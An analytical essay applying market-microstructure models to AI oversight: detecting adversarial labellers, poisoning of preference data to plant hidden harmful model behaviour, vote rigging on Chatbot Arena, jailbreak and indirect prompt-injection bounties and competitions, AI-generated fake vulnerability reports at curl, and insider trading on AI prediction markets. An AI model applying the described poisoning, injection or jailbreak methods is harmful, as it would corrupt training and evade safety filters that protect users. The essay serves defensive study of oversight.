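The model assumes that labellers err independently once the true answer is fixed, and that a labeller's error rates don't vary between items with the same true answer. It also needs many labels, and Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the number required grows with the number of labellers and with the square of the number of possible answers. With 100 labellers and ten possible answers, the overseer has to estimate 9,000 error rates. Many researchers therefore use a simpler version, the one-coin model, which gives each labeller a single accuracy.

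How much Dawid-Skene improves on majority voting depends on the data. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six sets of crowdsourced labels with known answers, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On music clips with about four labels each, majority voting scored 0.69 and Dawid-Skene scored 0.77. On images with about 51 labels each, both scored 0.99. On another set of images, with three labels each, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority voting.

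### A crowd's vote and a labeller's vote

We can derive the link with Glosten and Milgrom's model in one line. Suppose a share α of votes on a two-way question comes from people who know the answer, and everyone else guesses. The probability that a vote is correct is then:

α + (1 − α)/2 = (1 + α)/2

An anonymous vote from this crowd has the same weight as a vote from a single labeller with that accuracy. The earlier market in which 20% of customers were informed corresponds to a labeller who is right 60% of the time. So for anonymous votes on two-way questions, the Glosten-Milgrom model gives the overseer nothing beyond the one-coin model.

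The overseer can be more accurate if it knows who the experts are. Suppose ten people from this crowd vote on each item. If the votes are anonymous, the majority is right about 73% of the time, with ties decided by a coin flip. If the overseer knows who the experts are, it is right about 95% of the time, because it gets the right answer whenever at least one of the ten is an expert, and half of the time otherwise.

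If a share ν of votes comes from adversaries who always vote against the right answer, the accuracy of an anonymous vote falls to (1 + α − ν)/2. When α and ν are equal, the informed and adversarial votes cancel out.

Knowing who cast each vote makes these votes usable too. In a crowd where 10% are always right, 10% are always wrong and the rest guess, members of each 10% always agree with each other and always disagree with the other 10%. Any pair that includes a guesser agrees about half the time. After a few dozen shared items, the overseer can sort the crowd into two opposing camps and a group of guessers. Agreement alone doesn't show which camp is honest, but a single gold item would.

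### Twenty wrong answers in a thousand

A real adversary would probably not lie on every item. For example, a labeller who is normally right 80% of the time might label 1,000 items and deliberately give the wrong answer on 20 of them, perhaps all about the same medicine. The labeller would then get an expected 980 × 0.8 = 784 items right, so their expected accuracy would fall from 80% to 78.4%.

The standard error of an honest labeller's score over 1,000 items is about 1.3 percentage points, so the attack lowers the score by only about 1.3 standard errors. Roughly one in ten honest labellers of the same ability would score that low by chance. Among 500 such labellers, about 50 would look at least as suspicious as the adversary, so the base-rate problem applies here too.

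Randomly chosen gold items hardly help. If the overseer knows the answers to a random 100 of the 1,000 items, those 100 will include two of the 20 targeted items on average, with a 12% chance of including none. An honest labeller gets about 20 of the 100 wrong, give or take 4. The adversary gets about 21.6 wrong, and the two deliberate errors look the same as honest ones. Even if the overseer knew all the answers, the adversary would have to keep targeting items at the same rate for 2,500 items before the expected gap from an honest labeller reached two standard errors.

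Gold items work much better if the overseer can guess the target. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items are about the medicine, including all 20 that the adversary answers falsely, and the overseer checks 25 of those 50. An honest labeller would get about 5 wrong, give or take 2, and the adversary would get about 13 wrong. The overseer can then detect the attack clearly with a quarter as many gold items as before. But running the same test on hundreds of subjects for every labeller would again produce many false alarms.

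Collecting several votes on each item limits the damage from one adversary but not from a group. The table below assumes five voters per item. Honest voters are each right 80% of the time, and adversaries all vote for the wrong answer. Imbalance is the difference between the vote counts for the two answers, divided by the total number of votes, as in VPIN.

| Adversaries among the five voters | Targeted items the majority gets wrong | Average imbalance |
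|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

### What an imbalance measure would add

The last column shows why a measure like VPIN would detect adversaries poorly. Average imbalance is almost the same for an item with no adversaries as for one with four. It is 0.38 for an item with one adversary, and also for an item so difficult that five honest people all guess.

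Easy items also get one-sided votes. The average imbalance is 0.90 if 95% of honest people know the answer, and the same if 95% of people get a trick question wrong. Bartlett and O'Hara could use prices to leave out Kalshi trades with an obvious outcome. An item has no price before anyone votes on it, so the overseer would need some other estimate of how easy it is.

In the simplest version of item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, the log-odds that a labeller answers correctly equal the labeller's ability minus the item's difficulty. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated ability and difficulty from crowdsourced labels without using the true answers. But because the model estimates both from the same votes, an item on which a few adversaries oppose the crowd may just look harder than it is.

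Imbalance could be more useful for studying one labeller at a time. If a company randomises which answer appears on the left, a careful labeller should choose the left-hand answer about half of the time. Someone who chose it 80 times out of 100 would be six standard errors above that. This test can identify a worker who always clicks the same side, but it would miss an adversary who reads the answers.

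### Comparing labellers with each other

Labelling projects often check whether each worker agrees with the others. For *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither, with eight workers per post. They accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, but a few prolific workers still labelled posts without reading them. Rizoiu and colleagues flagged workers who agreed with the majority of the others less than 25% of the time, and replaced their labels. The share of labels that matched the majority then rose from 0.75 to 0.87 in one affected batch and from 0.71 to 0.91 in the other.

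This rule catches only some careless workers. A worker who picks at random from three labels will match the majority about a third of the time, so most workers who do this should pass. In the final dataset, 78% of posts were labelled "neither", so a worker who always chose "neither" would have agreed with the majority on most posts.

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) introduces a more careful penalty. Whenever labellers disagree about an item, each side splits one penalty point equally among its members. If eight people choose A and two choose B, each A voter gets 1/8 of a point and each B voter gets 1/2. The method flags the labellers with the highest average penalties as suspects.

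An adversary who knows how others will vote can defeat this version, so Jagabathula and colleagues also designed one that gives each side's whole point to one person and spreads the points as evenly as possible. They proved that it limits how many items a group of adversaries can corrupt, even if the adversaries know every honest label.

These guarantees require most labellers to be honest. The majority has to be larger if most items have the same true answer, because an adversary who always gives that answer will usually be right. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that if honest labellers never make mistakes, k adversaries can choose their labels so that no method based only on labels can distinguish them from k honest people, and the overseer can only guess which group is which.

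On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspects improved the accuracy of the combined labels by an average of 9.8%. This shows that the method finds unhelpful labellers, but nobody knows whether any of them meant harm.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half of the labellers to behave in any way at all, including perfect collusion. Their method starts from how often each pair of labellers agrees. If two labellers make independent errors and are right with probabilities p and q, then:

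2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With three independent labellers there are three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If each pair agrees 68% of the time, for example, each product is 0.36. Then 2p − 1 is either 0.6 for every labeller, so each is right 80% of the time, or −0.6 for every labeller, so each is right only 20% of the time. Kleindessner and Awasthi rule out the second solution by assuming that the independent labellers do better than chance.

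At least n/2 + 2 of the n labellers must be independent and better than chance, which means 52 out of 100. Exactly half is not enough, because Kleindessner and Awasthi constructed a case where the same agreement rates could arise whether the first half of the labellers is independent or the second half is.

The guaranteed precision also improves slowly. In the worst case, halving the error in the estimated accuracies requires about 256 times as many shared items.

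*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* also uses agreement rates, but can in principle work even when most labellers are adversarial. The agreement rates of honest labellers follow a simple pattern that colluding adversaries usually break, and the method uses this to split the crowd into two groups. To decide which group is honest, the overseer needs either an honest majority or one person it trusts.

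In simulations with 60 labellers, the method identified almost all adversaries who colluded on some items and gave the true answer on the rest. It did worse when adversaries imitated ordinary labellers by making honest-looking mistakes on the other items. When these adversaries corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and detected no attack. The adversary in the 1,000-item example is of this kind and corrupts 2% of items. If two such adversaries targeted the same 20 items, they would agree on about 686 of the 1,000 items, compared with 680 for two honest labellers. That difference is smaller than the standard error, which is about 15 items.

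Wullschleger and colleagues tested a much cruder threat. Using a set of animal photographs labelled by 20 people, they replaced all the labels from up to half of the annotators with random ones. Every method could handle a few such annotators. Dawid-Skene did better than item response models when there were few of them, and worse when there were many. Wullschleger and colleagues call these annotators adversarial, but they are noise contributors in the sense used here because their labels are random, so the test doesn't measure how the methods would handle a targeted attack.

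A few checks by the overseer can replace the assumption of an honest majority. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), a manager rates a small number of items and uses those ratings to decide which raters to believe. The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the size of the crowd, even if most raters are adversarial. But the method aims to pick out a set of mostly good items, so a few false ratings on targeted items could still get through.

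### Labellers who copy the same AI

Agreement between labellers is misleading if they all copy a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang et al., 2025) cites a study in which up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarising task. Copied preference votes are harder to detect than copied summaries because votes have no writing style to examine.

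Zhang and colleagues' solution is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by comparing their answers with other people's. The overseer first gets a chatbot's answers to the questions the labellers answered. Among questions that the chatbot answered the same way, the overseer then measures how much more often two labellers' answers match when they are answering the same question than when they are answering different ones.

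Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of the questions that the chatbot answers with A. Two honest labellers who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of these questions. One labeller's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question 53% of the time. An honest labeller's score is the difference, 15 percentage points. A labeller who copies the chatbot always says A, so they match an honest labeller equally often on the same question and on different ones, and score zero.

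The method works only if honest labellers agree with each other for reasons that the chatbot's answers don't capture. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition held on two datasets of subjective judgments when the overseer used the same language model as the copiers. The method handled people who copied or guessed on some of their questions. It can't reliably catch someone who works out an honest answer and then decides when to replace it. Zhang and colleagues say that catching such a person may require many checks against the truth. The adversary who lies on 20 items out of 1,000 would score only about 5% lower than an honest labeller.

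### Experts who disagree with the crowd

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a bad sign, so they can penalise people who are right when the crowd is wrong. If the pharmacist from the paracetamol example and one colleague are right and eight other labellers are wrong, Jagabathula and colleagues' first method gives each of the two four times the penalty it gives each of the eight. An expert who answers a wide range of questions will usually agree with the crowd often enough to avoid suspicion, but one who answers only questions that involve a common misconception could look like the worst labeller in the project.

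Wullschleger and colleagues likewise warn that their ability scores may be biased against people with valid minority views. With preference votes, there may be no correct answer. Jagabathula and colleagues define the true label of a subjective item as the majority opinion, so anyone who disagrees with the majority is wrong by definition.

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to choose an informed minority's answer over the majority's. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The overseer then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

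One of the paper's examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, while those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to make that mistake. Suppose 70 of 100 people say yes and expect 10% of the group to say no, while the other 30 say no and expect 25% to say no. The average prediction for "no" is 14.5%, but 30% say it, so the rule correctly chooses "no".

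The rule depends on honest predictions. Suppose 90 honest people correctly choose A and expect 10% to choose B. Ten adversaries choose B and claim to expect that nobody else will. The average prediction for B is 9%, below its actual share of 10%, so the rule wrongly chooses B.

It is probably safer to use disagreement to decide which items to check. If a labeller often opposes the majority, the overseer can have a specialist examine some of the disputed items. The labeller may turn out to be careless, adversarial or the best expert in the project.

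### How uniform pay selects the wrong people

The overseer's payment scheme also affects who takes part. *A Framework for Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing* (Wang and Ipeirotis, 2013) lists adverse selection among the problems that arise when companies hire strangers online for short tasks.

Suppose a company pays 10 cents per label. A careful labeller who spends a minute on each item earns $6 an hour, and a guesser who spends ten seconds earns $36. The careful labeller is more likely to find better-paid work elsewhere and leave. A company that pays the same for every label may therefore attract too few informed labellers, whereas a dealer's problem is too many informed customers.

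Higher pay can help. Hassairi (2016), in *Test of the Shirking and Sorting Efficiency Wage Models*, ran a field experiment on a US online freelance market. Higher wages increased effort by giving workers a reason not to shirk and, more strongly, by attracting more able workers.

Another option is to pay for accuracy. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not all. In the example above, a bonus for each correct gold item would reward guessing even more. If 5% of the items are gold, a careful labeller who is right 90% of the time gets 2.7 of them right in an hour, while the guesser answers six times as many items and gets 9 right by luck. To avoid this, the company would have to deduct pay for wrong answers or remove people with low accuracy.

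Labellers' choices between pay schemes could also be informative. Herbst (2025), in *Insurance and Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, offered data-entry workers a choice between a randomly set hourly wage and payment for each piece of work, to study which workers a fixed wage attracts. A labelling company could offer a choice between a flat fee and pay that depends on accuracy on gold items. People who know they are accurate should tend to prefer the accuracy-based pay, but so might an adversary who plans to answer almost everything honestly. An adversary who cares more about the attack than the money may accept either.

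### Poisoned preferences

Experiments on preference data suggest that a small number of false labels can do harm. *SAFER* (2025), a paper about models that learn from people's preference votes, summarises several of them. In one study, researchers gave a language model a hidden harmful behaviour by poisoning 0.5% of its preference data. In another, researchers manipulated a model by reversing 0.3% of the labels, and conventional defences did not stop the attack.

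In a set of 100,000 comparisons with one label each, 0.3% is 300 labels. Fifteen out of 100 labellers could supply that many by each lying on 20 of their 1,000 items, and each would be as hard to identify as the adversary in the earlier example. But they would have less control than the researchers, who chose which labels to change.

A larger set of honest data may offer more protection against false comparisons than it did against malicious documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes a 2025 theoretical analysis in which attackers add false comparisons to an existing dataset, and the number they need to mislead the training grows in proportion to the original data. The two results differ partly because they concern different kinds of training and different goals, so an overseer can't use either one to determine how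 many false labels it can safely tolerate.

Developers can try to filter out suspicious preferences before training or use training methods that are less sensitive to them. *SAFER* lists several filters and proposes another that uses interpretable features inside the model to find bad labels. But bad behaviour after training doesn't prove that anyone attacked the data, because ordinary annotation errors can also make a model's behaviour unpredictable or biased (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, 2026).

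### Planted votes on leaderboards

Public leaderboards are more exposed because anyone can vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used a simulation based on past votes to estimate that roughly a thousand dishonest votes would change the rankings on Chatbot Arena if the site had no effective defences. In the simulation, moving a model with about 20,000 genuine votes from second place to first took 696 dishonest votes, and moving another from fifth to first took 3,127.

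Such attacks take more work because the site randomly chooses which two models a visitor compares. The attacker in the simulation needed about 45,000 comparisons to cast those 696 votes. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard. It already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and was adding logins and more checks that visitors were human.

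A site could adapt Kyle's lambda by calculating how far each model's score moves for every extra vote in its favour, though nobody seems to have tested this. The results would show which rankings take the fewest votes to change, and so where to check votes most carefully, but they would not identify dishonest voters.

Filtering votes by their content is harder. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter that discards a vote if the winning model's expected chance of winning was below a threshold. Even with the threshold at 30%, the strongest attack still raised its target by more than six places. Such a filter also removes honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the other model's 25% chance is below the threshold, so the filter discards all of its wins and the first model appears to win every time.

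## Can the models sort red-teaming submissions?

Reviewers can usually repeat the attack in a red-teaming report, so a developer that runs a bounty can test the reports and pay only for those that pass. In effect, the developer makes a standing offer to buy reports of faults from people who know more about those faults than it does.

### A bounty as an offer to buy

The reward is like a market maker's bid, because anyone who has found a fault can sell it at that price. Reports of real, new faults are the informed order flow, and invalid reports and duplicates are the noise. The trade settles when a reviewer reproduces the fault.

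A market maker learns what an asset is worth only at settlement, after buying it, but a developer can reproduce a fault before paying for the report, so it rarely pays for a worthless one. It loses money mainly on noise, because reviewers spend hours checking reports that turn out to be worthless.

If only real faults pass the test, a report that passes describes a real fault no matter who sent it. The sender's record and the number of similar reports that week can help only before the test, when the developer decides which reports to examine. Inference from the flow of reports is therefore most useful where testing is slow or expensive.

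### Competitions with automatic judges

Checking attacks takes little human work in large public competitions, where software judges most of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition on the red-teaming site Gray Swan Arena. Participants competed for $171,800 by trying to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as managing medical records. Automatic judges gave the first verdict, and human experts heard appeals. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded.

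*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the same site, in which participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email. They saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted about a quarter of them (67,634). Even after this filtering, only 8,648 submissions (13%) succeeded.

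The top 50 users, about 11% of participants, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts, the submissions and the successes. If the same people led all three counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and found more because they tried more. A count of past successes would then show who tried most but would be little help in predicting whether their next submission is valid. An overseer who sorts reports by contributor also needs each person's success rate. Gray Swan has the data to test whether success rates persist, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026.

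Many of the successful submissions were near-duplicates. One participant produced 63 of them by making small changes to a single template. A measure that counts submissions would treat these as 63 separate discoveries.

Settlement was also unreliable, because many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. If a real attack works half the time and a false one never does, a reviewer who starts at even odds should still give the report a 6% chance of being real after four failed tests.

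Success on an easy task is weak evidence of a contributor's skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studies a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% completed the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has used bounties to test filters that stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and other weapons. It wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters on nearly every question about these weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one bounty, for which Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked at least three.

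These participants filed 113 reports for rewards of up to $15,000 each. No report contained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Sharma and colleagues found that the participants with the best reports had mainly exploited the grading scheme, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. These participants were informed about how the bounty paid, much as the winning traders in the Netflix market were informed about Kalshi's wording.

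In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 of the 13,960 users got past at least one of eight questions. These users, 2.4% of the total, made more than a third of all attempts. Four entrants passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Mistakes by the automatic judge affected only 0.26% of verdicts.

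*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test of a later system, in which about 198,000 attempts produced a single high-risk finding.

| Programme | Participants | Attempts or reports | Result | Paid or offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes | $171,800 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes | $40,000 |
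| Sharma and colleagues | 183 active | 113 reports | No universal jailbreak | $95,000 |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 13,960 | Over 800,000 attempts | Four passed every question | $55,000 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Not stated | About 198,000 attempts | One high-risk finding | Not stated |

A measure like PIN or VPIN would not help find one success among 198,000 attempts, because that success has no visible effect on the total flow. The developer has to test the individual attempts instead.

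### When is a report worth checking?

Checking is much slower when people have to do it, as the records of curl show. Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its bug bounty covered ordinary software faults, but a developer that receives complicated red-teaming reports faces a similar decision.

In an early count in *curl bug-bounty stats*, 73 of 477 reports (15.4%) described real vulnerabilities. By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports did, according to figures from curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, quoted by the website coclaw. Each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours, or about six person-hours at the middle of that range.

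Let p be the probability that a report is valid, V the value to the developer of learning about a real fault, R the reward and c the cost of checking. The expected gain from a check is:

p × (V − R) − c

Suppose V is $8,000, R is $2,000 and an hour of work costs $100, so c is $600. These dollar figures are invented. If 15.4% of submissions are valid, a check gains about $320 on average. If 5% are valid, it loses $300 on average, and would still lose $200 if the reward were zero. Too many invalid submissions can therefore close a bounty, whereas the market in Glosten and Milgrom's model can close when too many customers are informed.

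The developer can avoid some of the loss by using each contributor's record to estimate p. One simple method is to treat every newcomer as if they had already sent 20 reports, one of them valid, and then add their real results.

| Contributor's record | Estimated chance that the next report is valid | Expected gain from checking it |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 5% | −$300 |
| 0 valid out of 10 | 3.3% | −$400 |
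| 1 valid out of 5 | 8% | −$120 |
| 3 valid out of 5 | 16% | +$360 |
| 10 valid out of 20 | 27.5% | +$1,050 |

A developer that followed this table strictly would never check a newcomer's reports, so no newcomer could build a record. It may be worth losing money on first reports to find the experts. Suppose one newcomer in ten is an expert whose reports are valid half of the time, and the rest never send a valid report. Checking a first report still loses $300 on average, but 5% of these checks reveal an expert, whose later reports are worth $2,400 each. The checks pay for themselves if each expert found sends at least three more reports.

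A cheap preliminary test can do even better. Suppose running the sender's demonstration costs $20, and 90% of valid reports pass but only 10% of invalid ones do. Of 100 newcomers' reports, about 14 would pass, and 32% of those would be valid. Giving only those 14 a full check turns the average loss of $300 per report into an average gain of about $166.

Contributors' records are more useful when the team doesn't have time to check every report. Suppose 70 reports arrive in a week, ten from people with the best record in the table and 60 from newcomers, and the team can fully check ten. Picking ten at random finds 0.8 valid reports on average, while picking by record finds 2.75 but leaves about three valid reports from newcomers unread.

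### The flood at curl

During 2025, AI tools made it easy to write convincing reports about faults that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one in which the supposedly faulty function was made up and the crash never happened.

Curl tried several ways to discourage such reports, as Stenberg explained in a talk covered by LWN, a technology news site. A form asking senders whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could return with a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl ended its bounty, which it said gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

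Reports became less frequent at first. In March, curl returned to the bounty platform HackerOne without offering rewards. Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that invented reports stopped being a problem after that, although almost every report now involved AI. But by April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026.

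Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only gambling on a payment. But AI tools were also improving, and more than twenty other open-source projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they too were receiving more reports of decent quality. Google's experience gives some support to the idea that rewards attract bad reports, though the two programmes differ in too many other ways to settle the question. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because of a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions.

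The loss of rewards does not seem to have driven away curl's best contributors. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the security company Aisle found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person ever had. But Aisle sells AI security tools, so it benefits from the publicity. An AI developer that stopped paying independent red-teamers might lose more of them.

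By autumn, most of the reports were accurate but minor. One message from Anthropic's scanning service listed 45 possible vulnerabilities, 44 of which the service rated as low severity (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Contributors' accuracy records are less helpful when many reports are like this, because a person can be right every time and still report nothing important. An overseer would also have to record how serious each person's past findings were.

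Curl next sorted reports by severity. Around October 24, it was receiving about ten reports a day. Two days later, it began requiring people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

Another approach is to penalize invalid submissions, as some bounty platforms do with deposits. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair software faults, multiplied each team's score by a measure of its accuracy. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, most teams had more than 80% of their demonstrations of faults judged valid. For two teams, fewer than a third of the repairs were valid, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks. The review doesn't show how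 accurate the teams would have been without the penalty.

### What the reports leave out

Even a developer that checks every report learns only about the faults people choose to report. Someone who finds a fault may keep it secret, exploit it or sell it to someone else.

Suppose that finders could sell each fault they found elsewhere for between $0 and $50,000, with every price equally likely, and that they accept the best offer. A developer that pays $15,000 per fault would receive 30% of the faults and miss all the ones that other buyers value most. Doubling the reward would bring in 60%. In either case, the developer could not tell from the reports how many faults it had missed.

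People who find an attack may also delay reporting it in the hope of a larger reward. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day of its public demonstration, and nobody passed every question until the sixth. We can't tell from the timing whether participants needed that long, tried harder because of the money, or held back a finished attack. A developer that raises its reward whenever reports stop coming in gives people a reason to wait.

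The payment rule can also hide part of a finding. Sharma and colleagues point out that their participants earned the reward once they got answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. Anthropic also chose participants partly for their ethical judgement, which makes sense for a bounty but excludes the people Anthropic most needs to worry about.

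A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. In August 2026, Stenberg wrote that AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. Within days, Aisle had found six more vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), published on the company's own website.

Duplicate reports can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Suppose one group finds 20 faults and an independent group finds 30, including 10 of the same ones. The second group found half of the first group's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 60. The groups have found 40 between them, which leaves about 20. But if both groups use the same AI tool, they might share 18 faults instead of 10. The same calculation would then suggest that only one or two remain, even if the tool had missed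 many others. Stenberg says that curl receives duplicates because people use the same AI tools. The estimate also leaves out any faults that people have found but kept to themselves.

An adversarial contributor can mislead a developer by sending only true reports. Someone who knows of a serious weakness in how a model handles financial data could instead report 50 real but minor faults in its medical advice. Every report would pass the test, and the sender would build an excellent record. A developer that divided its repair budget by number of reports would then spend too much on the medical faults and too little on the financial weakness.

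To guard against this, the developer can choose what some of the testing covers. It could assign testers to subjects at random, pay them for their time whether or not they find anything, and compare their results with volunteers' reports. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They hid the models' names and listed the models in a different random order for each participant. Most models then attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, although participants were still free to choose their targets.

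## What can the models do for AI forecasting markets?

Forecasts fit the finance models best of the three kinds of oversight data. An overseer who uses the prices of contracts on AI releases as forecasts can calculate lambda and VPIN much as Bartlett and O'Hara did. The results are still hard to interpret, because some traders may know what a company is about to do, want the forecast to be wrong, or be able to change the outcome.

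### Contracts on one company's decision

In mid-June 2026, Kalshi traders were betting on when Anthropic would restore access to its model Fable 5 after restrictions by the Trump administration. According to Kalshi's news site, prices implied a 57% chance before July 1, 67% before July 10 and 75% before July 17. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported on another contract that depended on one company's decision.

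A few executives or officials settle such questions, and their colleagues may hear the answer days before the public. By Bartlett and O'Hara's definition, these are single-name markets, where extremely one-sided trading predicted losses for market makers. A contract on total US spending on data centres would be closer to a broad-based market, since nobody knows in advance what every company will spend.

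AI contracts also seem to have enough trading to calculate VPIN. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, lists between $351,000 and $1.24 million of trading in each of several contracts on Claude releases. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate VPIN from only 20 blocks of $500 at a time, and even the smallest of these contracts would fill about 700. But they used only blocks with an average price between 30 and 70 cents. When the GPT-6 contract jumped from 19 cents to 84, that rule would have excluded the most profitable purchases, those below 30 cents.

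When contracts cover several dates, a monitor should measure trading on each date separately. Someone who knew that access to Fable 5 would return on July 5 could buy YES on "before July 10" for 67 cents and NO on "before July 1" for 43 cents. The pair costs $1.10 and pays $2. Adding up YES and NO purchases across all the dates would make this trading look balanced.

### Inside knowledge at AI companies

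Evidence of such trading has come from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI dismissed an employee, and its applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes *Wired*'s report, also describes 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486. New wallets that appear for one event fit the profile in the account screens described earlier. As with those screens, nobody has published how many of the suspicions are correct.

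The Google case is better documented, though so far it consists of allegations. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to the office's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the engineer looked up confidential data in an internal tool and then traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". Between October 15 and December 4, 2025, the account risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million.

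If every one of those bets won, the account paid an average of about 70 cents per contract. A screen for successful longshots, such as ACDC's, might therefore have flagged only part of its trading. Most of the reported profit came from bets on Google's list of the year's top searches, but Gizmodo reported that the same account had earlier won over $150,000 by picking the launch day of Gemini 3.0. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention that bet, which may have won through inside knowledge, skill or luck.

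Google said the tool was open to all its employees, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). So an outsider who assumes that only a launch team could know a company's secrets may greatly underestimate the number of possible insiders.

Gizmodo's coverage of the OpenAI dismissal noted that prediction platforms had once courted people with inside information because their bets add a "signal". Employers have more reason to object, because if staff bet on a launch, the price can reveal the date to competitors. Yet when Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other organisations in early 2026, few had explicit policies on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception, having updated its policy before it dismissed the employee.

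### How the exchanges responded in 2026

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two large exchanges, tightened their rules in spring 2026. *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, links the changes to guidance from their US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The guidance required contracts not to be "readily susceptible to manipulation" and defined insider trading as the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty. Hours after Polymarket announced its changes, Kalshi introduced technical blocks to stop politicians trading on their own campaigns and athletes trading on their own leagues.

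Polymarket said it used a "multi-layered monitoring system" and could refer suspicious trades to law enforcement. CBS News reported that Ben Schiffrin of Better Markets, which campaigns for financial reform, doubted the revised policies would work.

In June, Kalshi began giving every proposed market a risk score before listing it. The score considers six things:

- whether the market concerns company results or events, such as product releases
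- whether one person or an opaque group decides the outcome
- how important the market is
- whether it complies with regulations
- whether people with no legal duty to keep quiet may know the answer
- whether it has a connection to war or other violence

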